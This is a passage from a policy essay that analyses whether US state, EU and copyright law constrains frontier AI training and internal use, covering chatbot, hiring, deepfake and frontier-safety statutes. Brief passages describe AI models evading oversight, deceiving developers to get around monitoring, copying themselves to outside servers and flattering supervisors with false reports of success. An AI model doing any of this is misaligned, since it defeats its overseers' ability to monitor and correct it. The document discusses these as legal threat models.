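| California SB 243 (from January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Offering one to a Californian | Self-harm protocol, disclosure, precautions for minors | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater |
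| California SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | Offering a new or substantially changed one | Child-risk assessment, limits on behavior, audits | $15,000 per affected child for each violation |

### Hiring and firing

Under New York City's law, an independent auditor has to test an employer's screening software every year. The auditor works out how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compares each rate with that of the group it selects most often:

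$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

If the software passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so it doesn't require an employer with a very low ratio to change anything.

Few employers seem to have complied. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the others may not have used such software. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's review of 32 companies had found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's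 auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

New York City's law places no requirements on the companies that build the models, but Colorado's 2024 act, which dealt with hiring and lending, did. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, imposed duties of care, and required risk assessments and notices to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). xAI, the frontier developer behind the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the act, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement in the meantime.

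Colorado legislators replaced the act in May 2026, before anyone had to comply with it, by votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new act mainly requires a developer to give businesses that use its software documentation describing what the software is for, what categories of data it was trained on, its known limitations and how a human should review its output.

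Most general-purpose chatbots will be exempt even from that. The law firm ZwillGen points to an exemption for chatbots and assistants that are not marketed or intended for consequential decisions, as long as the company's use policy prohibits using them that way. A frontier developer that doesn't market or intend its chatbot for these decisions can therefore stay outside the act by prohibiting them in its terms of use. The act also excludes some software that a company builds for internal purposes and doesn't provide to others for such decisions, which describes the internal-only developer fairly well.

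Enforcement will probably be gentle at first. Violations carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030 the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least another year.

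In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that covered hiring, promotion, discipline and firing, because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use harmless tools, as HR Dive reported. On September 30, 2026, he signed SB 947, a narrower version that leaves out hiring. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on software, a person has to corroborate the result with evidence such as personnel files, peer reviews or the employee's own work.

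The internal-only developer could fall under all three of these laws, but only as an employer. It would need an audit if its model ranked applicants for a New York office. If the model monitored California staff for leaks and the company fired an engineer mainly because of the model's reports, a person would have to check the evidence. These duties would be the same for any other employer, such as a supermarket, and don't depend on what the model can do or what research it is carrying out.

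Another California law, which Newsom signed the same day, comes closer to covering research automation. It requires employers to notify workers in writing if AI is responsible for mass layoffs, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This is a partial exception to the lack of state rules on job loss. A developer that replaced hundreds of its engineers with an unreleased model would presumably have to notify them, purely because of how it used the model internally. That is a counterexample to premise 3 as worded, although sending the notice would not delay any research.

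### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfake laws mostly apply to people who share the images and websites that host them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The removal rule covers services that mainly host what their users post, so it applies to a frontier developer only if the developer also runs such a service, as Google does with YouTube. The developer must then remove the images from that service regardless of which model produced them.

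California's law extends liability further, to companies that supply deepfake pornography services. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists new protections against deepfake pornography among the bills Newsom signed that October. One of them, AB 621, lets victims sue anyone who knowingly helps to distribute the images. It presumes that a company is helping if it keeps supplying a deepfake pornography service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. This could apply to a frontier developer that sold such a service access to its model. The developer could comply by closing the customer's account, without changing the model.

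Neither law requires anything of a developer that uses its models only internally. Its image model might be able to produce fakes of anyone, but the developer doesn't publish the images, run a platform or have customers.

### Companion chatbots

The companion-chatbot laws that California and New York passed in 2025 apply to *operators*, the companies that offer a companion chatbot to the public. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies California's SB 243 as the first to include protections specifically for minors. New York's law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer the user to a crisis service and remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. SB 243 has a similar self-harm protocol but requires the reminders only for minors, as TechInformed reported.

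SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT can qualify even if most people use it for homework. The definition excludes bots that a company uses only for internal research.

California also has the strictest chatbot law of 2026, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe it as the only American law that requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. It is named Adam's Law in the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

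An operator must either determine whether each user is a child, normally from age information that the device or app store supplies, or treat every user as one. A child's account must by default have no memory of earlier conversations and no push notifications, and it must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and using excessive flattery.

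Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of these duties, so one careless mistake that affected 100,000 children could cost $500 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue. The fines under the New York City law, by contrast, are small enough that a large employer could pay them for years with little effect on its finances.

SB 1119 exempts a company that offers a companion chatbot only to its employees, contractors and similar personnel, for use at work. A frontier developer could therefore give its most capable model to thousands of its own staff, and the act would apply to that model only once a member of the public could talk to it.

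A second bill from that session, AB 2023, failed without a veto from Newsom. As introduced by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks in February, it would have raised the minimum damages under SB 243 from $1,000 to $1,500, according to LegiList (2026). Its title was later changed to match that of SB 1119. It went to the inactive file on August 30 at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). Wicks coauthored Padilla's bill, which passed the next day, so the two had probably agreed to proceed with only one bill.

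### Duties that reach into the model

A developer that uses its models only internally is an extreme case. Real frontier developers sell products, and a legal duty that applies to a product can force them to change the model behind it. SB 1119 contains the best examples.

#### Behavior toward children

SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" and leaves the method to the company. To make a chatbot behave differently with a 14-year-old, a company can add instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or run a second program that checks every reply and blocks the bad ones. It can also train the model further on examples of how to talk to children, and either keep the result as a separate version or give it to all users.

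Some of the 14 behaviors are easy to filter. A program can recognize a sexual image or an offer to diagnose an illness in a single reply. Flattery and emotional dependence are harder to filter, because they build up over a conversation and no single sentence is obviously wrong. Developers would probably need to train the model further to reduce them reliably. Keeping separate versions of the model for children and adults is expensive, and the act allows a company to skip age checks if it gives all users the protections meant for children. So a rule about children might also change the model that adults use.

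This is the most plausible route from a product rule to the way a company trains its model. But the changes come late in training, after the long and expensive stage in which the model acquires most of its abilities. The company could also leave them out of the version its researchers use, just as it can give staff a "helpful-only" model. Work on flattery might help safety research a little, because a chatbot that praises a teenager's bad poem has a similar fault to an AI research assistant that tells its supervisors a failed experiment worked.

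EPIC notes that Newsom vetoed a second chatbot bill in 2025, AB 1064, which contained more substantial limits. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. A developer can't honestly promise that about a model whose only protection is a filter, because users regularly get around filters. The developer would have had to change the model itself or exclude children.

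A draft of SB 1119 had a milder standard of the same kind, a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Legislators added this duty and then deleted it, along with punitive damages (CalMatters, 2026). A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended its "overly prescriptive and burdensome" obligations, according to an Assembly committee's analysis (California State Assembly, *SB 1119*). The remaining obligations are mostly steps that a company can complete even if its model occasionally misbehaves.

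#### Children's conversations as training data

One clause of SB 1119 does restrict training. From July 2027, an operator may use personal information gathered from a child's conversations only as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child asked for, keep users safe or comply with the law. Training a new frontier model on those conversations seems to fall outside all three purposes. A company might argue that improving the model "maintains" the chatbot, and a court would then have to decide whether the word covers that.

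Other states may also restrict training. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber, among the bills that would do so.

This clause and the layoff notice together refute the strict form of premise 3. The clause probably delays developers very little, though. They already have to identify children's accounts for other reasons, so they can leave children's conversations out of the next training run and still use web text, code, purchased data and adults' conversations. The clause does not apply to the internal-only developer, which has no child users.

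#### Removing the ability to make an image

SB 1119 requires operators to prevent, among other behaviors, the depiction of a child user or anyone else in obscene material, "including a sexual deepfake". A company can remove sexual images from the training data so that the model never learns to produce them well. Stability AI, a British company, filtered adult images out of the data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. A company can instead train a finished model to refuse such requests, or leave the model unchanged and use separate software to block the requests and the resulting images.

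Filtering the training data is the only one of these measures that changes the main training run, and neither the deepfake laws nor SB 1119 requires it. It makes most sense for a company that lets people download its model, because users can remove a filter that runs alongside the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can rely on such a filter, which it can add in days. Even completely losing the ability to generate nude images would hardly matter to research automation, because writing code and designing experiments don't depend on it.

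An older federal law is more demanding because it applies even to a developer that never releases anything. It makes it a crime to knowingly possess sexual images of real children, so a developer that found them in its training data would have to delete them. The law predates the backlash against AI by decades, so it can't be one of the backlash's effects.

#### Risk assessment before release

Of the duties in these laws, SB 1119's risk assessment seems the most likely to slow development. Before a company offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot to Californians, it has to evaluate the risk of each kind of harm to children, document its methods and take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. "Substantially modified" includes any update that materially changes what the chatbot can do, and frontier developers release such updates several times a year.

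Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and the assessment takes two months. Customers get the model in May instead of March, but the developer's own researchers can use it from March 1, and work on its successor can start as early as it would have without the assessment. The public release date is neither $t_s$ nor $t_e$, so the delay does not change the length of the alignment window unless lost sales or the demands on staff attention slow down the next model.

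Two months is also probably too high. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and a company can reuse one it did under another law if the scope is similar. Developers already test new models before releasing them, and much of the assessment work may fit into that time without delaying the release further.

The audits could take longer. Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue need their first audit by January 1, 2029. After that, a new chatbot needs an audit before its public release, and so does an update to an audited chatbot if the company's own assessment shows that the update increases the risk to children. A developer that wants to release an update quickly would therefore have a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased. The auditor checks whether the company has established and followed the policies the act requires, but cannot approve or reject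 the model.

A developer can also avoid the wait by excluding children, since the duty to assess applies only to operators that allow child users. It still has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it can release a new model to adults as soon as the model is ready and to teenagers once the assessment is finished.

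## Copyright claims over training data

Copyright can apply much earlier than rules on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots, which mostly take effect when someone offers a model or uses it on people. Writers, musicians and publishers object that AI companies copied their work to build the models, and a developer that only uses its models internally makes such copies too. That makes copyright the hardest case for premise 3, since a judge who upheld this objection could in principle stop a training run.

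### What a developer copies

A developer copies a book several times before a model learns anything from it. It downloads or scans the text, stores it, removes errors and duplicates, cuts it into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and loads them onto the training chips. The finished model doesn't contain a file of the book. But models memorize passages that appear often in their data, such as famous song lyrics, and the right prompt can make a model reproduce them almost word for word.

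American law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying is *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. Purpose and market effect usually decide the AI cases. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Developers argue that training qualifies because it analyzes books rather than republishing them. Authors reply that the resulting model competes with them.

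European Union law has no general fair-use defense, but it allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out.

| Case | Latest stage | Result on training | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (California) | Settlement approved, July 2026 | Fair use, but keeping pirated copies was not | $1.5 billion |
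| Kadrey v. Meta (California) | Ruling, June 2025 | Fair use, on the evidence these authors offered | None for training |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (federal appeals court) | Ruling, September 2026 | Not fair use, for a direct competitor | Liability for 2,243 copied summaries |
| New York Times v. OpenAI (New York) | Awaiting a ruling | Undecided | None yet |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) | On appeal | Memorized lyrics are unlawful copies | Injunction on nine lyrics, damages to follow |

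### Bought and pirated books

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It also bought printed copies, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the copies Anthropic had bought. But he ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. In his view, a pirated copy replaced a sale, whatever Anthropic did with it afterwards.

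That left only the piracy for trial, but the possible damages were still large. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving a loss, normally from $750 per work to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the roughly 482,000 books in the case, the total could have been between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and kept its models. When a second judge gave final approval in July 2026, authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, AP (2026) reported. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026).

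At $20 a copy, the same books would have cost less than $10 million, under 1 percent of the settlement. Scanning them would have added to that, but a developer can clearly afford to avoid Anthropic's mistake by buying its books, and it can then train on the same text.

Judges disagree about how much the piracy matters. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by Richard Kadrey and 12 other authors, although Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. Chhabria treated the downloads as a step toward training and judged the two together. The authors lost because they had almost no evidence that Meta's models hurt their sales. He thought other authors might win with better evidence of "market dilution". For example, a model could produce so many cheap romance novels that human authors sell fewer, even if no machine-written book copies theirs.

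Both disputes continue in the New York litigation against OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) argues in its brief that the law doesn't recognize dilution as a harm. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports the developers and would consider pirated sources only when assessing market harm. But Judge Sidney Stein has let authors pursue a separate claim that OpenAI downloaded their books from pirate libraries, according to Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*. OpenAI could therefore win on the training claim and still face a payment like Anthropic's over the downloads.

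### Training a competitor

In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a court ruled against a company over the act of training itself. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those opinions.

Ross trained its AI on about 25,000 memos that it hired a contractor to write. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), upheld the trial judge's finding that Ross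 had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Ross had argued that it used them only for training and never showed them to customers. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the panel considered training an intermediate step toward a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360 (*3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Madigan, writing for a trade group of copyright owners, thinks the court's reasoning also applies to chatbots (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance calls the decision wrong and bad for fair use in general (*Third Circuit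 affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

Madigan has a point about hidden copying, because the panel gave Ross little credit for keeping the headnotes hidden. But the panel also stressed that Ross sold a substitute for Westlaw and that its system generated no new text. A chatbot does generate new text and doesn't compete directly with most of the books it was trained on, though it comes closer to competing with a newspaper when it answers questions about the news. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while the cases against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are in New York and California.

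Ross shut down in early 2021 because it couldn't raise money while the lawsuit was pending. A copyright claim can therefore stop an AI company before any judge has ruled. However, Ross was a startup whose investors could stop funding it, and the frontier developers have kept raising billions while publishers and authors sue them.

### The case against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The case is now before Judge Sidney Stein, together with claims by other news organizations and by authors. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organizations each asked him to decide central questions without a jury. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the responses users received across 20 million chat logs, while the news organizations counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had copied (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million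 article copyright case*).

Stein had not ruled by late November. If he finds infringement, the damages will depend heavily on what counts as one work. The publishers want damages for each article, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). At the normal minimum of $750 per work, 10.8 million articles would cost $8.1 billion, and at Anthropic's rate of $3,000 they would cost about $32 billion. But the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work, so the total would be far smaller if Stein counted each day's newspaper as one work.

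The US government (2026) sided with OpenAI, telling the court that restricting the development of language models would hold back science and American prosperity. It wants judges to assess internal training separately from what a model shows the public, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party but makes a similar distinction. It argues that training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

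If Stein accepted this distinction between training and output, copyright would mostly restrict products. OpenAI would have to change or license what ChatGPT displays, but its researchers could keep training on the same articles. The Ross panel was less willing to separate training from output, so a higher court may have to settle the question.

### Memorized lyrics in Germany

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, won the clearest order against a frontier developer. On November 11, 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized song lyrics and that the memorized text was itself a copy. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany (*GEMA v. OpenAI*). Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the judges refused to apply the exception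 for text and data mining because lyrics kept in the finished model no longer serve any analysis.

In theory, this reasoning is a serious threat to developers. If a model contains unlawful copies, running it in Germany could also be unlawful, and nobody knows how to remove a few texts cleanly from a trained model. The order itself, however, concerns only nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests that OpenAI might comply by filtering its output, buying licenses or retraining future versions. A filter would leave the lyrics in the model, so it is doubtful that it would satisfy the ban on storing them. Moving the model to servers outside Germany would end the storage there. Neither filtering nor moving the model would interrupt training in the United States.

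OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the case is pending before a higher court in Munich. In July 2026 GEMA also won against Suno, which makes music generators. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the Munich court barred Suno from copying certain songs or training on them without permission. This order does cover training, but only on a handful of songs, and it isn't final either.

A Hungarian publisher's case against Google has brought the same questions to the EU's highest court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges that training a language model involves copying, but that this copying neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works nor unreasonably harms their owners. His analysis favors the developers, but he recommends that the court not answer the questions about training because there is no evidence that Google trained on this publisher's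 articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He thinks chatbots may sometimes infringe publishers' rights when they retrieve news articles live to answer a question. The court doesn't have to follow his advice.

### What could stop a training run

Copyright law can slow a developer down in three ways: a court can issue an injunction against training, a court can order the developer to destroy a dataset or model, or licenses can cost more than the developer can or will pay.

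An American judge who finds infringement doesn't have to grant an injunction. To get one, the copyright owner must show that money would not make up for the harm and that an injunction would not hurt the public interest. The licenses that publishers have already sold would help OpenAI on the first point, since they suggest that money is an adequate remedy, and the government's statement would help it on the second.

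A court can also impose a more drastic remedy, ordering the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment for making them. In its 2023 complaint, the Times asked for the destruction of models and datasets that contain its work. This threat has weakened with time. Particle News reports that Stein limited the authors' claims to models from GPT-3 through GPT-4o Mini and struck out references to GPT-5 and its successors. An order to delete those older models would hardly affect OpenAI's current research. The authors would have to bring new claims over the newer models, and the Times case has already lasted almost three years, longer than a model stays at the frontier.

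#### The price of text

The Anthropic settlement, at $1.5 billion, is the largest known payment. Days before it became public in September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement was nearly a third of a year's revenue at that rate, but the rate had reached $14 billion by February 2026. In November 2025 the company agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft alone, 20 times the cost of the settlement. A company that can make that commitment would not postpone a training run to save $1.5 billion.

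Licenses from individual publishers cost even less. OpenAI has agreements with more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic and Vox Media (OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*). The Wall Street Journal put the value of OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, at more than $250 million over five years.

A duty to license all training data is the most plausible way for copyright to slow frontier training, because the obstacle would be the number of owners rather than the price. Sag argues that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. Most web pages belong to people who have never registered a copyright and whom a developer would struggle to find. A developer would have to leave out whatever it couldn't license, and the delay would depend on how much the model needed that text.

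A frontier AI developer probably doesn't need any one plaintiff's work. If an article averages 1,300 tokens, the 10.8 million articles in the publishers' case against OpenAI contain about 14 billion. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the articles would make up about 0.1% of a dataset that size, and the 482,000 books in the Anthropic case perhaps 0.4%. Books are more valuable than their share suggests because they are long, coherent and well edited. According to PayAuthors, the publishers themselves say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalize, so the companies had no good reason to take it. If the experts are right, removing the articles would not set OpenAI back much.

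#### Training without the disputed text

Developers can also replace some human writing with *synthetic data*, meaning text that a model produces. An existing model can restate the facts from a web page in new words, or write exercises and worked solutions. Copyright protects an author's wording but not facts, so this lowers the legal risk. Developers still depend on some human writing, because the model that produces the synthetic data learned from human text.

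Practice on tasks needs even less text. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that this method raised one model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 16 to 71 percent. It works best where a computer can check the result, as it can for much of the coding in AI research, so the abilities that matter most for automating research are among those that depend least on novels and newspapers. But DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, so practice can't yet replace that earlier training.

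In 2025, researchers trained two small models on the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power, so developers can build a competent model without disputed works. But those Llama models were already at least two years old, and nobody has published a comparable test at the frontier. A complete ban on unlicensed text might delay developers by months or longer.

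Even that would not necessarily lengthen the alignment window, because developers could keep adding chips during the delay, as in Gan's model. They could also use their existing models to write replacement data, unless a court ordered those models destroyed. Plaintiffs have no reason to time a ban to fall within the window or to exempt safety research from it.

No frontier developer has publicly blamed copyright for a late model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, four days after a judge gave preliminary approval to the settlement. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra a year later over safety concerns, according to TechSpot. A company might keep quiet about a delay caused by legal problems, so there may have been small delays that aren't on the public record. The record does show large payments to authors and publishers, and good reasons for developers to buy books instead of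 stealing them. Copyright does constrain training, contrary to the wording of premise 3, but so far it has cost frontier developers money and has not noticeably delayed their models.

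## Rules and pauses that reach frontier training and internal use

Copyright applies to training only because training involves copying, but frontier rules apply to it directly, even if the company never sells a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, the European Union has rules for general-purpose models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training. Regulation therefore does affect frontier work. But a law can bind a developer without slowing it down, and a frontier law may have little to do with public anger.

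### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois gives developers until 2028 to meet its main duties. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds that the three laws have practically identical thresholds. Each law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

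| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Statement to file before developing a model | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
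| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws mainly require a company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. They define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

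The enacted text of SB 53, in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains three main provisions on internal use:

- The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".
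- If the developer assesses catastrophic risks "resulting from internal use", it must regularly send summaries of its findings to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same words. New York added the quarterly summaries only when it amended its law in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer in California can choose a different timetable by telling the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

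These provisions can apply to developers that use their models only internally, while the rules on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots barely affect such developers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, so its duties can begin before a release. But no clause specifies how thorough an assessment has to be, what result should stop the company from using the model, or what "extensively" means.

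The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company that sells nothing may have no revenue, however much it has raised from investors. Unless its affiliates earn more than $500 million, it would not have to write a framework or send any summaries, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than it sounds. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model copied itself to an outside server without deceiving or hurting anyone, the developer might have nothing to report.

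### Whether a state could stop a training run

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a license, but neither law lets the regulator reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer that kept an unreleased model in California would not have to file in either state.

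The laws could stop a training run indirectly, because all three penalize a developer that breaks its own framework. If a company's framework promises to halt training once a model passes a certain test of its ability to make weapons, continuing to train after that point would be illegal. But the company decides whether to make this promise, and it can revise the framework later. It must publish a material change with a justification within 30 days, though no clause requires it to wait before acting on the new version.

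The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, so a $1 million penalty was less than 40 minutes of revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and none of the three laws gives the attorney general a specific power to halt training. Bad publicity would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

Illinois's audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that the act requires of auditors. But the audit is annual, so a company can go ahead with a new model without waiting for one, and the auditor can recommend changes but not order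 them.

None of the three laws limits research automation. A developer could report that an unreleased model does most of its research, describe the risks and continue. Its quarterly summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so voters wouldn't learn their contents directly. New York's regulator can pass the summaries to other agencies and may add reporting requirements, but it would need new legislation to limit the pace of automated research.

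The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, defends this approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write this year's technical tests into a statute. But information lengthens the alignment window only if somebody acts on it, and these laws leave any action almost entirely to the developer.

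### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a company with $14 billion in revenue could be fined up to $420 million.

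However, these duties depend on the European market. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. An explanatory recital adds that the duties don't cover a developer's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product and don't affect people's rights.

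A developer could argue that research automation is such a process. The Commission might reply that a model that designs next year's product is essential to providing that product. But if the researchers work in San Francisco and the model never reaches a European customer, the Commission would still struggle to show that the act applies.

The code of practice that accompanies the act goes further. Signatories promise to evaluate a model at chosen points during its development, and to continue developing or using it only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. No other current rule comes as close to halting a training run. But the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it has to justify to the Commission. If the Commission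 disagreed strongly, it could have the model withdrawn from the European market, but the developer could still use it for research in the United States.

In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software. Those duties were due to begin that August, and the Commission had proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Companies that train frontier models have therefore had to comply earlier than companies that use AI to rank job applicants, the reverse of the usual American pattern.

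### Bills in Congress

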